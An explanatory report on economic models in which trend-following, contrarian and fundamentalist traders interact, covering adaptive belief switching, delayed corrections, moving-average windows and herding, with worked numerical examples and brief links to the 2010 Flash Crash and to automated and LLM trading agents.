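# Can delayed trend-following algorithms destabilise markets? Adaptive belief models, the 2010 Flash Crash and AI trading agents

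## What do trend followers, contrarians and fundamentalists do to a price?

Trend followers buy an asset after its price has risen and sell it after its price has fallen. Since the 1970s, economists have built models of markets in which trend followers trade alongside people who use other rules. In many of these models the price never settles, but swings in cycles or moves in a way that looks random even though the model has no random element. Computer programs now do much of the trading in real markets, as they already did in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour. Newer programs learn to trade by trial and error or use a large language model to decide what to trade. Whether such programs can destabilise a market in the way the models describe depends on how their orders affect the price.

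### Value, orders and price impact

The fundamental value of an asset is the sum of its expected future payments, discounted to today. Discounting means counting a payment for less the later it comes, since money in hand could earn interest in the meantime. For a share with a constant average dividend ȳ and an interest rate r, Hommes (2005) derives a fundamental value of ȳ/r in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*. A yearly dividend of $5 and a rate of 5% give a value of $100. In a real market, traders have to estimate future dividends, so two people who both trade on value may disagree about whether the price is too high.

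Many exchanges run an order book, which is a list of limit orders. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a set number of shares at a stated price or better. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best available price. Suppose the book holds offers to sell 500 shares at $100.01, 500 at $100.02 and 1,000 at $100.05. A market order to buy 1,200 shares uses up the two cheapest offers and part of the third, so the next buyer has to pay $100.05. Market makers are firms that stand ready to buy and sell, usually by posting limit orders on both sides. They lower their prices when they have to buy and raise them when they have to sell.

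Price impact is how far a given net order (purchases minus sales) moves the price. Farmer and Joshi, in *The price dynamics of common trading strategies*, use the simplest workable version, in which a single market maker fills every order and shifts the price by

log P(t+1) − log P(t) = ω/λ,

where ω is the net order and λ is the market's liquidity, the order size that would multiply the price by e, about 2.7. Twice the order gives twice the shift in the logarithm, and the shift is permanent.

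In market data, however, the average impact of a large order grows with the square root of its size, according to Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025) in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, and part of the move fades once the order is complete. The speed of execution hardly matters. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) compares two orders of equal size, one making up 0.1% of market volume while it runs and the other 1%. Under the law, both have the same impact. These are averages over many orders, however, so they are a poor guide to the impact of a single order that meets a nearly empty order book. Books can also thin out during a trend, as in one model reviewed in *Econophysics* (2009), where traders who see a trend place their limit orders further from the current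 price.

Economists disagree about why trades move prices. The traditional view is that buyers tend to know something about an asset's value, and the price moves to reflect what they know. Maitrier and Bouchaud argue instead that prices move mostly because people trade, whatever their reasons. Trend followers bring no news about the asset, but if the market treats their orders like any others, they can still push its price away from its fundamental value.

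### Three rules on one price path

A trend follower buys after the price rises and sells after it falls, and a contrarian does the opposite. A fundamentalist buys when the price is below fundamental value and sells when it is above. In the table, fundamental value stays at $100. The trend follower and the contrarian trade 100 shares for every dollar of the last day's price change, and the fundamentalist trades 100 shares for every dollar of difference between the price and fundamental value.

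| Day | Price | Trend follower | Contrarian | Fundamentalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95 | – | – | buys 500 |
| 2 | $97 | buys 200 | sells 200 | buys 300 |
| 3 | $100 | buys 300 | sells 300 | no order |
| 4 | $104 | buys 400 | sells 400 | sells 400 |
| 5 | $103 | sells 100 | buys 100 | sells 300 |
| 6 | $98 | sells 500 | buys 500 | buys 200 |

On day 3 each rule gives a different order. On days 2 and 5 the contrarian and the fundamentalist trade against each other. A contrarian needs no opinion about value, and will sell an asset that is rising from a price far too low. Some of the literature still treats the two as the same. *Generalized minority games with adaptive trend-followers and contrarians*, for example, uses "contrarians" and "fundamentalists" as names for one group.

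Farmer and Joshi tested each rule alone, against the market maker and a stream of random shocks. Their results are less clear-cut than the usual expectation, repeated in *Econophysics*, that fundamentalists stabilise a market and trend followers destabilise it. In their model, a rule sets how many shares a trader wants to hold, and the order is the change in that holding. A trader who buys shares today will therefore sell them at some point, and the sale also moves the price.

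Suppose trend followers hold shares in proportion to the price change over the last ten steps. A chance rise makes them buy, which lifts the price further. Ten steps later the rise drops out of their calculation and they sell. The price therefore trends briefly and then reverses, in a fading pattern that repeats about every 22 steps. This makes prices vary more than the shocks that drive them. Contrarians, who use the same rule with the sign reversed, can also add to volatility.

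Fundamentalists can also fail to bring the price to the asset's value. When the value jumps they buy, but as the gap narrows they want fewer shares and sell some back. If the purchases for a given gap move the price by half of that gap, the price ends up only a third of the way to the new value. If they move it by more than the whole gap, the price swings grow. Buying for as long as the asset is underpriced, like the rule in the table, does keep the price close to the value, but the traders' holdings can grow without limit.

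The same professional can be a trend follower when forecasting the next week and a fundamentalist when forecasting the next year. *Heterogeneous Agent Models in Economics and Finance* (Hommes, 2005) describes questionnaires from the 1970s and 1980s in which currency specialists expected recent movements to continue over the next week to month, but to reverse over six to twelve months.

### Feedback, and three things called delay

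When trend followers buy, they push the price up, which gives them a reason to buy more. This is positive feedback, in which a price move causes trades that push the price further in the same direction. In negative feedback, the trades push the price back, as when fundamentalists sell an asset that has risen above its value.

Negative feedback calms a market only if it comes in time. Suppose the price has stood at $108 for some days and the value is $100. Fundamentalists then start to trade, moving the price each day by half of the gap they see. If they act on the latest price, it goes to $104, $102 and $101. If they act on a price two days older than that, it goes to $104, $100, $96 and $94. The price reaches $100 on the second day, but the traders keep selling because they are still reacting to the earlier price of $108. It later rises to $104.50 on the tenth day before falling again. These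 swings slowly die out, but they would grow if the traders moved the price by 70% of the gap each day. Without the delay, the same 70% push would bring the price close to $100 within days. Sansone and Garofalo (2018), in *Asset Price Dynamics in a Financial Market with Heterogeneous Trading Strategies*, find such overshooting in a fuller model, even when every trader is a fundamentalist.

Delay here means the time between a price and the trade that responds to it. The word is also often used for the averaging window, which is the period of past prices from which a trader computes a trend, and for the decision interval, which is the time between an agent's decisions. A program that computes a trend from 200 days of prices, decides once a day at the close and sends its order a millisecond later has a very long window but almost no delay. A language model that reads the last five minutes of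 prices and takes thirty seconds to answer has a short window and, for a fast market, a long delay.

The 22-step rhythm in Farmer and Joshi's market comes from the averaging window, and their traders always act on the latest price. A step has no fixed length. Farmer and Joshi take it to be the time in which the fastest traders notice a price and react, anywhere from a minute to a day, so a result about ten steps can't be converted to clock time without choosing a step length.

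### Steady states, cycles and chaos

A steady state is a price that stays where it is as long as nothing disturbs it. It is stable if the price returns after a small knock. An early model by Beja and Goldman (1980), which Hommes sets out, gives an exact condition for stability when fundamentalists and trend followers trade together:

a > c(b − 1).

Here a is how strongly fundamentalists move the price, b is how strongly trend followers move it, and c is how quickly trend followers revise their estimate of the trend. If b is below 1, the market is stable for any values of a and c. If b is above 1, a high b can destabilise the market, and so can a high c, because trend followers are then judging the trend from very recent prices.

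Past that limit, the swings in Beja and Goldman's equations grow forever, which real prices cannot do. Chiarella (1992) accounted for trend followers' limited money by making their demand level off as the trend strengthens. The growing swings then settle into a cycle that repeats the same prices. Day and Huang (1990) modelled a market in which one group buys above value and sells below it, while a better-informed group trades heavily only when the price nears an extreme. For some parameter values, the price rises and falls in spells of irregular length, even though the model has no random element.

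This is chaos, irregular motion produced by fixed rules without chance, in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which nearby paths separate. If two runs of a model start with prices a hundredth of a cent apart and the exponent is 0.1 per day, the gap will be about a dollar after 92 days, provided it keeps growing at the average rate. With a negative exponent, the gap would shrink to nothing. A positive exponent indicates chaos only when the price stays within bounds, because two paths that both grow without limit also separate. Sansone and Garofalo therefore give no exponent for the runs in which their price oscillates more and more widely.

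Chaotic prices are partly predictable. Hommes shows that a method that forecasts by searching the past for patterns like the latest one does well on prices from a chaotic model, but quickly loses its advantage once the model includes random noise. Real prices contain a lot of noise, so chaos is far easier to establish in a model than in market data. None of the three models just described needs traders to change their rule, though switching can be added.

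### Copying and reacting alike

In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say an investor herds if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it on finding that they stayed out, or the reverse. This definition is stricter than the common usage, in which many traders selling at once are often called a herd. In the paper's example, 20 of 100 investors think a market is worth entering and 80 do not. If a few of the 20 happen to decide first, some of the 80 may take those purchases as a sign of knowledge and follow, until most of the 100 have made an investment they would have rejected had they pooled their views.

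After a sudden rise in interest rates, many investors hold fewer shares because they have read the same news, not because they have copied each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding". From here on, this report uses the term "correlated response", which covers agents that act alike because they share models, data or instructions. For example, two trend-following programs with the same averaging window buy together even if neither has any information about the other. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard a common reaction to real news as efficient, but that judgment does not apply to a thousand copies of one program with the same mistake in it.

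Trading records seldom show whether traders copied each other or reacted separately to the same news. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticised earlier empirical work for finding clusters of similar trades and calling them herding, when a public announcement could have caused them. With software agents, an experimenter can test for the difference by hiding the agents' trades from one another and checking whether they still trade alike.

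### Which automated traders are trend followers?

"Algorithmic trading" covers programs with little in common. An execution program carries out a decision that somebody else has made. If a fund wants to sell a million shares, for example, the program splits the order into small pieces and spreads them over the day. Its trades need not depend on trends or value, but it can still become part of a feedback loop if, say, it sells faster when trading volume rises and its own sales help raise that volume.

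A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and end the day with almost none. The term doesn't specify what rule the programs follow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *concept release on equity market structure* (2010), published in the Federal Register less than four months before the Flash Crash, lists four strategies such firms use: passive market making, arbitrage (profiting from price gaps between related assets), structural strategies (exploiting features of the trading system itself) and directional trading (betting on where the price will go). Of these, only directional trading could obviously include trend following.

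Programs with a fixed trend-following rule are the simple case, because a person wrote the rule. Nobody wrote one for the two newest kinds of trading agent. An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward, usually profit. An LLM agent uses a large language model to read market information, such as prices and news, and to choose trades or make forecasts. Its behaviour depends on its training and instructions.

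Such agents have to be classified by what they do. Farmer and Joshi offer a workable test, in which a strategy is trend following on a given timescale if its holdings rise and fall with the price change over that time. A strategy may pass on one timescale and fail on another, as with the currency specialists' weekly and yearly views. An experimenter can show an agent a price path like the one in the table and look at its orders, especially on days when the rules disagree. The question is then whether each kind of program behaves like one of the traders in the models and trades late enough, and in large enough amounts, to move a price as they do.

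## How can switching between trading rules make prices cycle or turn chaotic?

Traders in an adaptive belief model move towards the rule that has recently done better, unlike those in the early models of Beja and Goldman, Chiarella, and Day and Huang. This switching can itself destabilise the price. The standard version is in Brock and Hommes (1998), *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*. With only two rules, the model is small enough to work through on a calculator.

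### Pricing, forecasting, scoring and switching

In each period, traders divide their money between a safe asset, which pays interest r, and a share with an uncertain dividend. Let R = 1 + r, and let x(t) be the share's price in period t minus its fundamental value. With an average dividend of $1 and interest of 10%, the fundamental value is $10, so a price of $11 means x = 1.

Traders want more shares the more they expect to earn on them above the safe interest rate. The price settles where all their demands balance, with no market maker in between:

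R·x(t) = n₁(t)·f₁(t) + n₂(t)·f₂(t) + …

Here n is the proportion of traders using a rule, and f is that rule's forecast of next period's deviation. If everyone expects the share to be $1.10 too expensive next period, it is $1 too expensive today.

Each forecast is a multiple of the last known deviation plus a constant:

f(t) = g·x(t−1) + b.

Fundamentalists have g = 0 and b = 0, so they expect the price to return to value. A nonzero b represents a constant bias, optimistic if positive and pessimistic if negative. Trend followers have a positive g. They extrapolate the gap between price and value rather than the latest price change, so they need to know the value. Hommes reports similar results for rules that use only past prices.

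Traders then score each rule by its latest profit. Leaving out surprises in the dividend, the score is

U(t−1) = [x(t−1) − R·x(t−2)] · [g·x(t−3) + b − R·x(t−2)] / (aσ²) − C.

The first bracket is what a share earned above the safe interest rate. The second bracket, divided by aσ², is the number of shares that a user of the rule held. The term aσ² combines traders' dislike of risk with the risk they see in the share. C is the cost of using the rule, such as the cost of researching a company's prospects.

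Finally, the logit formula turns scores into proportions of traders:

n₁(t) = exp(βU₁(t−1)) / [exp(βU₁(t−1)) + exp(βU₂(t−1)) + …].

The intensity of choice, β, measures how strongly traders react to differences between the rules' scores. At β = 0 they ignore the scores and spread evenly across the rules, and as β grows towards infinity they all switch to the rule with the highest score. The formula follows from assuming that each trader sees the scores with some random error, which is smaller when β is higher.

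Traders in this model rely on old prices in two ways. They forecast tomorrow's price from yesterday's because they don't yet know today's. They also judge each rule by a completed trade, and the forecast behind that trade used a price three periods old. In *Rational Animal Spirits*, Brock and Hommes defend this timing by arguing that traders can respond only to profits they have observed. The lag is a fixed number of trading periods, whereas continuous-time models allow a delay of any length.

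### Free trend following against costly research

Suppose fundamentalists pay C = 1 per period for their research, while trend followers pay nothing and forecast 1.2 times the last deviation. Let R = 1.1 and aσ² = 1. When the price is very close to value, neither rule has much to win or lose, so the scores differ only by the research cost. The trend followers' share is then

n = 1 / (1 + exp(−βC)).

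Fundamentalists forecast a deviation of zero, so the pricing equation becomes x(t) = (n·g/R)·x(t−1). At β = 1, trend followers make up 73% of traders and each deviation is 0.80 times the last, so a small disturbance dies out. At β = 3, they make up 95% and each deviation is 1.04 times the last, so the disturbance grows. Disturbances start to grow once n passes R/g = 11/12, which happens at β = ln 11, or about 2.40.

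*Is more memory in evolutionary selection (de)stabilizing?* (Hommes, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2012) derives a general formula for this threshold, which gives ln 11, or about 2.4, here. *Nonlinear asset-price dynamics and stabilization policies* (Schmitt, Tramontana and Westerhoff, 2020) also finds 2.4. *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance* (Hommes and Wagener, 2008) reports a slightly lower 2.37, an approximate figure that accompanies a diagram.

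The instability arises because traders sensibly stop paying for research into a share's value when the share is correctly priced, since the research then brings no extra profit. The more strongly they respond to this saving, the fewer fundamentalists remain to correct the price when it strays. If research were free, half the traders would be fundamentalists when the price was near value, and the price would be stable there at any β.

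### From a wrong but steady price to cycles

Just above β = 2.4, the price drifts away from value and settles at a new level, either too high or too low. Mathematicians call a change in the kind of motion a bifurcation, and this one a pitchfork, because one stable steady state gives way to two. In the example, the new levels satisfy

x² = (1 − ln 11/β) / 0.12.

At β = 3, this gives a price of $11.29 or $8.71 for a share worth $10. At the higher price, the $1 dividend is less than the safe interest on $11.29, so fundamentalists gain by betting against the share. Their trading earns about 0.20 more per period than trend followers' trading, but their research costs 1. As a result, eleven in twelve traders follow the trend, which is just enough to hold the price where it is. If the price rose further, betting against it would earn more, and more traders would become fundamentalists.

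At a higher β, this correction is too strong given its delay, because traders respond sharply to the last profit after the price has already moved on. A stability calculation shows that small disturbances around the mispriced level start to grow at β = 3.33, the value that Hommes and Wagener report. The price then cycles instead of staying steady, with each cycle at first taking about 16 periods. This change from a steady state to a cycle is called a Hopf bifurcation.

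The table shows one run of the equations at β = 3.6, starting from deviations of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The share of trend followers in each row determines the price in that row.

| Period | Deviation from value | Trend followers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.19 | 97% |
| 10 | $1.53 | 96% |
| 15 | $1.84 | 94% |
| 17 | $1.87 | 92% |
| 19 | $1.69 | 85% |
| 20 | $1.34 | 73% |
| 21 | $0.57 | 39% |
| 22 | $0.03 | 5% |
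| 23 | $0.02 | 53% |
| 24 | $0.02 | 97% |

The price climbs slowly because nearly everyone follows the trend. As it rises, betting against the share becomes more profitable, and a few traders switch to the fundamentalist strategy. The climb slows and then reverses, which adds to the fundamentalists' profits and draws in more traders. Almost all of the fall happens in five periods, without any news about the company. With the price back near value, research no longer pays for itself, and within two periods nearly everyone is following the trend again. The price then takes more than 60 periods to drift back to $0.90 away from value.

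At still higher β, the cycles give way to chaos. Hommes and Wagener calculate a positive Lyapunov exponent for large values, but it is less clear exactly where chaos begins. Hommes labels the motion at β = 3.6 chaotic. Hommes and Wagener, using the same parameters, call it quasi-periodic, meaning the price keeps a regular rhythm but never repeats exactly. Schmitt and colleagues also find cycles there, so cycles at this value are well supported but chaos is not.

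Brock and Hommes had found a similar mechanism in 1997, in a model of a farm market. Producers must decide how much to grow before they know the price. They can pay for a perfect forecast or assume for free that the last price will repeat. The free forecast makes output, and so the price, overshoot. In Hommes's example, the steady price becomes unstable at β of about 0.77. There is a mathematical proof that this model is chaotic for more than isolated values of β. But the chaos disappears if β is infinite and nothing disturbs the market, because everyone eventually buys the perfect forecast at once, and the price lands exactly on its steady value and stays there. A small random shock in each period is enough to restart the swings.

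### Contrarians make the price alternate

In these models a contrarian has a negative g, and so expects an overpriced share to become underpriced, whereas an everyday contrarian sells after any rise. If contrarians with g = −1.2 replace the trend followers and everything else stays the same, a small deviation from value is multiplied by −n·1.2/1.1 each period. The threshold is again ln 11, but past it the price keeps alternating between above and below value, a change called a period-doubling bifurcation.

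At β = 3, the price alternates between about $10.28 and $9.72. This error of about $0.28 is much smaller than the $1.29 sustained under trend following. Contrarians forecast each price from the one two periods earlier. In a two-period cycle those prices are equal, so contrarians always expect the price to be on the wrong side of value. Their losses grow quickly as the swings widen, which keeps the swings small. With these numbers, the alternation stays stable until β is about 9. Beyond that, the price starts to circle around each of its two levels, and at higher values of β the motion can become irregular.

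Contrarian trading, which means selling after price rises and buying after falls, can partly calm a market of fundamentalists and trend followers. Schmitt and colleagues add a public authority that trades this way to the example at β = 3.6. If it trades at least 0.32 shares per dollar of price change, the cycles stop, but the price stays at one of its wrong levels. Contrarian trading responds only to price changes, so it doesn't correct a wrong price that has stopped moving. In runs with random shocks, this policy lowers volatility but increases the average error in the price. Trading against the gap between price and value works better. By their stability condition, about 0.07 shares per dollar of gap is enough to make the correct price stable.

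### Why losing rules survive

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators can destabilise a price only by buying high and selling low, which would lose them money and drive them out of the market. According to Hommes, this argument helped justify models in which everyone is rational.

Trend followers in the two-rule example lose to fundamentalists on every trade. A trader who holds an overpriced share needs the overpricing to grow by 10% a period to match the safe interest, but it can never grow by more than g/R − 1, or about 9%. Trend followers survive because they avoid the research cost, which on average exceeds their trading losses.

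Prices can cycle even when research is free. Hommes describes such a market, in which fundamentalists compete with permanent optimists and pessimists. The price begins to cycle at β of about 37, though it never becomes chaotic. As β grows without limit, the cycle settles into a pattern that repeats every four periods, over which all three groups earn the same average profit. Switching towards recent winners creates positive feedback even though nobody in this market extrapolates a trend. When the price rises, the optimists profit, other traders join them, and the price rises again.

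Adding trend extrapolation to the biased forecasts, and a fourth group that only extrapolates, produces chaos at a high β, again without research costs. Hommes and Wagener find that fundamentalists do win in the long run here, with their accumulated wealth rising on average while that of the other groups falls. Traders keep switching to the losing rules because they look only at the latest profit, and trend following is profitable while a bubble lasts. Friedman's argument depends on losers running out of money, but the model assumes that traders buy as many shares when poor as when rich, so losses never force them out.

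Hommes and colleagues show that the effect of longer memory on stability depends on how traders combine past profits. If traders add up past profits, giving each period half the weight of the next, the threshold in the two-rule example falls from 2.4 to 1.2, so memory makes the market less stable. If they use a weighted average, the threshold stays at 2.4. Brock and Hommes report a case that supports Friedman. When research is free, memory is unlimited and traders adjust profits for the risk they took, any price path that stays within bounds returns to value.

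Adjusting for risk does not always remove the cycles. Gaunersdorfer, Hommes and Wagener (2008), in *Bifurcation Routes to Volatility Clustering under Evolutionary Learning*, combine risk-adjusted profits with trend followers who abandon the trend when the price is far from value. For some parameters, a stable steady state and a stable cycle coexist, so a small disturbance dies out but a larger one can start swings that continue indefinitely.

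### Rules chosen by hand, narrow ranges and noise

Economists who give up perfect rationality can choose from countless imperfect rules, and could pick the ones that produce the result they want. Letting profits decide which rules spread limits this freedom, but the modeller still chooses the starting list. Hommes and Wagener explain a solution they proposed with Brock in 2005, called the "large type limit". The modeller draws many rules at random from a probability distribution instead of choosing two or four. As the number of rules grows, the market behaves more and more like a single system of equations that depends only on the distribution.

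In the simplest case, every rule is a fixed bias and the biases average zero. The equation is then

R·x(t) = α·[x(t−1) − R·x(t−2)], with α = βσ₀²/(aσ²),

where σ₀² measures how widely the biases differ. The price is stable if α is below 1 and unstable above it. Stronger reactions to profit, greater disagreement and less caution about risk all push the market towards instability. When the rules also extrapolate from the last three prices, simulations go from a steady price through cycles to chaos as β/(aσ²) rises. Chaos therefore does not depend on a few hand-picked rules, although the modeller still chooses the distribution, and traders can't invent new rules later.

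The two-rule example is more fragile. If g is below 1.1, the price is stable at any β. If g is above 1.21, which is R², the price may diverge to infinity. Bounded cycles and chaos are assured only between these values, and the range shrinks to between 1.01 and 1.0201 at an interest rate of 1%. If trend followers abandon their rule when the price is far from fundamental value, as in the model by Gaunersdorfer and colleagues, the price stays bounded for stronger trends. The numerical values of β also mean little outside their own model, because β multiplies profits and so depends on the units of profit.

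Most of the exact results describe a market without random shocks, but every real market has them. In the two-rule example without shocks, a price that starts above value keeps cycling above it. Schmitt and colleagues find that small random orders are enough to make the price jump at irregular times between this cycle and a similar one below value. The booms and crashes therefore continue, but the noise hides the regular pattern behind them.

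Statisticians now use noisy versions of the model to test estimation methods, as in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) and *Two-way Guidance* (2026). These tests use simulated prices, so they can show whether a method recovers the model's parameters but not whether real traders behave this way.

Hommes and Wagener report a model estimated on yearly data for the S&P 500 share index from 1871 to 2003. One group of traders expects 80% of a deviation in the price-to-earnings ratio to remain after a year, and the other expects the deviation to grow by about 10%. The two forecasts differ clearly, and the data reject a model without switching. However, the estimated intensity of choice, β, is 7.5 with a standard error of 4.9, which is too imprecise to rule out zero. Hommes and Wagener regard this as a common problem with such models,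 because large changes in β barely alter the proportion of traders in each group.

The estimates also imply a more stable market than the two-rule example. Trend followers outnumber fundamentalists only after a deviation has grown by more than 7.4% in a year, but even if everyone followed the trend, the deviation would grow by only about 2%. Without new shocks, the price therefore returns to its fundamental value. Hommes and Wagener attribute the start of the late-1990s boom to good news about the internet. On this evidence, switching prolonged and enlarged the boom but did not start it. The estimates describe changes over years, so they are weak evidence about traders who react within seconds. Researchers can use laboratory markets, where an experimenter sets the fundamental value, to study more closely which rules people choose.

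## Does acting on old prices make a market less stable?

In a continuous-time model, a modeller can gradually lengthen the delay or the averaging window and see when the market becomes unstable. Acting on old prices destabilises some markets but makes no difference to others. Lengthening the window can also destabilise a market at first and then make it stable again as the window grows further.

### A correction that arrives late

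As before, let x be the price minus the fundamental value. Let x′ be the rate at which x changes. Suppose fundamentalists push the price back in proportion to the gap they saw a time τ ago:

x′(t) = −a·x(t−τ).

Here a is the strength of the correction. Without a delay, the gap closes smoothly however large a is. With a delay τ, the outcome depends only on the product aτ. If aτ is below about 0.37 (1/e), a price that has been steadily too high returns to value without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), it overshoots but the swings die out, and above 1.57 the swings grow. If a is 0.5 per day, the swings therefore grow once the delay exceeds about 3.1 days.

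The limit of π/2 comes from asking when the price could repeat the same cycle forever. Putting x = cos(ωt) into the equation gives

−ω·sin(ωt) = −a·cos(ωt − ωτ).

The two sides match when ωτ = π/2 and ω = a, so aτ = π/2 and the delay is a quarter of a cycle. As the price passes through its fundamental value, traders are still reacting to the peak a quarter of a cycle earlier, so they push the price hardest when no correction is needed.

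In the earlier daily example, in which fundamentalists used prices two days out of date, the swings grow once the traders move the price by more than 62% of the gap each day. In the continuous equation with a two-day delay, the threshold is 79%. It is lower in the daily example because the traders also keep to each decision for a whole day while their information gets older. Any agent that decides only at intervals, as LLM agents do, has the same problem.

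Delay has a different effect on orders that push the price away from value. Suppose fundamentalists respond at once, while traders who expect a gap to persist respond to an old one:

x′(t) = −a·x(t) + c·x(t−τ).

Whatever the delay, the price returns to value if c is smaller than a, and the gap grows if c is larger. A longer delay slows that growth. With a = 1 and c = 1.2 per day, the gap eventually doubles every 3.5 days with no delay and about every 23 days with a five-day delay. In these two equations, a delay causes instability only when the late orders correct the price.

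### Comparing the price with its average

Many trend followers compare the latest price with an average of past prices. *Market Stability Switches in a Continuous-Time Financial Market with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He, Li and colleagues, 2009) models a market of such traders and fundamentalists, in fixed proportions. A market maker raises the price when there are more orders to buy than to sell. Trend followers buy when the price is above its average over the last τ units of time, and their demand levels off when the difference is large. He, Li and colleagues call τ a "time delay", but the trend followers in their model respond immediately to the latest price, so τ is the length of the averaging window.

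When the price is close to value and every price in the window has equal weight, the model reduces to

x′ = −a·x + b·(x − m),

where m is the average of x over the window. The strengths a and b combine how strongly each group reacts, its share of the traders and the market maker's speed. Rearranging gives

x′ = −(a − b)·x − b·m.

With a = 1.1 and b = 1, trend followers cancel most of the fundamentalists' immediate correction, reducing it from 1.1 to 0.1. The other 1.0 acts on the average of past prices, so the trend followers in effect delay most of the correction, even though no trader reacts slowly.

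If the window is very short, the average is almost the same as the current price and the market is stable. To find where stability ends, one can again look for a cycle that repeats forever. Let θ be the angle through which the cycle turns during one window, with 2π for a full cycle. Two conditions must hold:

sin θ / θ = 1 − a/b  and  τ = θ² / [b(1 − cos θ)].

For a = 1.1 and b = 1, the first condition requires sin θ/θ = −0.1, which holds only at θ = 3.50 and θ = 5.68. The second condition then gives windows of 6.3 and 182. The market is stable for windows shorter than 6.3, unstable between the two values, and stable again above 182. If the unit of time is a day, fundamentalists alone would close two thirds of any gap each day, and the cycle that appears at a window of 6.3 days has a period of about 11 days.

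The same two conditions give the unstable windows for other strengths of the fundamentalists, with b kept at 1.

| Strength of fundamentalists (a) | Windows that make the price unstable |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | all above 4.2 |
| 1.0 | all above 4.9 |
| 1.1 | 6.3 to 182 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 to 30 |
| 1.3 | none |

The lowest value of sin θ/θ is −0.217, so the first condition has no solution once a is more than about 1.22 times b. Fundamentalists who are more than about 22% stronger than trend followers therefore keep the price stable, however far back the trend followers look.

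If fundamentalists are weaker than trend followers, a long enough window always makes the market unstable. At a = 0.9, windows just above 4.2 produce growing swings, and with windows above about 400 the price keeps moving away from value without swinging. This growth is unlimited only in the simplified equation. In the full model, trend followers' demand levels off, so fundamentalists eventually outweigh them and the price cycles within bounds.

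In *Dynamics of Moving Average Rules in a Continuous-time Financial Market Model*, He and Zheng (2009) derive a limit we can use to check these numbers. With equal weights, stability cannot change at any window longer than 2b/(a − b)². For a = 1.1 and b = 1, the limit is 200, and the changes at 6.3 and 182 are both below it. Beyond the limit, the market is stable if a is larger than b and unstable if a is smaller, as in the table.

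### Why a longer window can restore stability

He and colleagues describe the return to stability as surprising, because economists usually expect longer averages to make trend followers more disruptive. Two later works offer different explanations. Li's *Asset Price Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Time Delays* (2014) argues that a trend computed over a very long window is smooth and insensitive to price changes, so trend followers become less active. He and Li's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Adaptive Behaviour in a Continuous-Time Asset Price Model* (2012) argues that the long window gives strong trading signals, but fundamentalists limit what trend followers can do.

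The simplified equation supports He and Li. Over a long window, the highs and lows largely cancel, so m stays near zero. The trend followers' order, b(x − m), is then close to b·x, so they react to almost the whole deviation from value. The late correction, −b·m, nearly disappears. The price returns to value only because the fundamentalists' immediate push is slightly stronger than the trend followers'.

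That leaves the market stable, but the price is only weakly pulled back towards value. With a = 1.1 and b = 1, the net correction under an extremely long window is 0.1, compared with 1.1 if fundamentalists traded alone. If random orders keep disturbing the price, its typical distance from value is about 3.3 times (the square root of 11) what it would be with fundamentalists alone.

He and Zheng find the same weakness when they add random orders and a changing fundamental value to their model. With a window of 3, the price follows the fundamental value closely, and with a window of 12 it swings around that value in cycles. With a window of 28, the model without noise is stable again, but with noise the price strays from the fundamental value for long periods. This kind of stability would give little reassurance to a regulator concerned about mispricing.

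The published examples also weight recent prices more than old ones, with the weights fading at a rate k. In the first example of He and colleagues, both groups have a strength of 0.7 and k is 0.05. The market is unstable only for windows between 8.56 and 26.75, and at a window of 16 it settles into a stable cycle. With equal weights, the same market would be unstable for every window above about 7. Fading helps because it limits how much the oldest prices count, which changes the condition for stability at very long windows from a > b to a + k > b.

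He and Zheng's second example narrowly fails this condition, with a = 1, b = 1.1 and k = 0.06. The market is stable for windows up to 4.18, becomes unstable, recovers between 27.7 and 29.65, and is unstable for all longer windows. They show that the number of switches between stability and instability is even when a + k is above b and odd when it is below. In one of their examples the market switches four times. So testing a single longer window doesn't show whether lengthening it further would help or harm stability.

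### Adding switching and herding

The traders in these models never change their rule. In He and Li's model, traders switch towards the rule with the higher accumulated profit, according to a continuous-time version of the logit formula. Lengthening the window can still first destabilise the price and then stabilise it. In their main example, the price is unstable for windows between about 7.45 and 31.09 and stable for shorter or longer ones.

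Near fundamental value, switching affects stability only through the proportion of traders using each rule. Fundamental research costs slightly more than trend following, so at an intensity of choice of 2, about 51% of traders follow the trend when the price equals value. In the first example of He and colleagues, which otherwise uses the same settings, the split is exactly even and the unstable range is 8.56–26.75. Increasing the share of trend followers by roughly one percentage point widens that range to 7.45–31.09. In He and Li's 2011 working paper of the same title, the intensity of choice is 0.5, the split is closer to even, and the range is in between, at 8.24–27.89.

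A window of 8 therefore keeps the price stable at an intensity of 0.5 but not at 2. This agrees with Brock and Hommes's finding that stronger reactions to past profits destabilise the price. By He and Li's condition, even very long windows no longer keep the price stable in this example once trend followers exceed 51.8% of traders, which happens at an intensity of about 3.6.

Switching has a larger effect once the market is unstable. At a window of 16, He and Li find wider price swings with switching than without it. In the working paper, the fundamentalists' share moves between 49% and 50.2% at a switching intensity of 0.5, and between 41% and 55% at an intensity of 2. The swings in these examples are regular cycles, not chaos.

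Any comparison with fast trading depends on the time scale. In their simulations with noise, He and Li set the unit of time to one year, which would make the unstable windows roughly seven to 31 years long. The equations can describe a faster market, because multiplying a, b and k by the same number divides the critical windows by that number. But to get the same instability from windows of seven to 31 minutes, traders would have to move the price about half a million times as fast.

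Li adds herding in a model developed with Di Guilmi and He. Traders change rules at random, at rates that depend on recent profits and on how many traders use each rule. A parameter v scales these rates, and Li uses it to measure the strength of herding. Changing v doesn't affect whether a small disturbance dies out, but it affects how far the price moves when the model includes shocks.

In a market where value starts at 1, a window of 3 gives a standard deviation of the gap between price and value of 0.82 with herding and 0.25 without it. With a window of 16, it rises to 1.21 with herding and 0.47 without. The fundamentalists' share covers almost the whole range from 0 to 100% with herding, but only about 35% to 75% without it.

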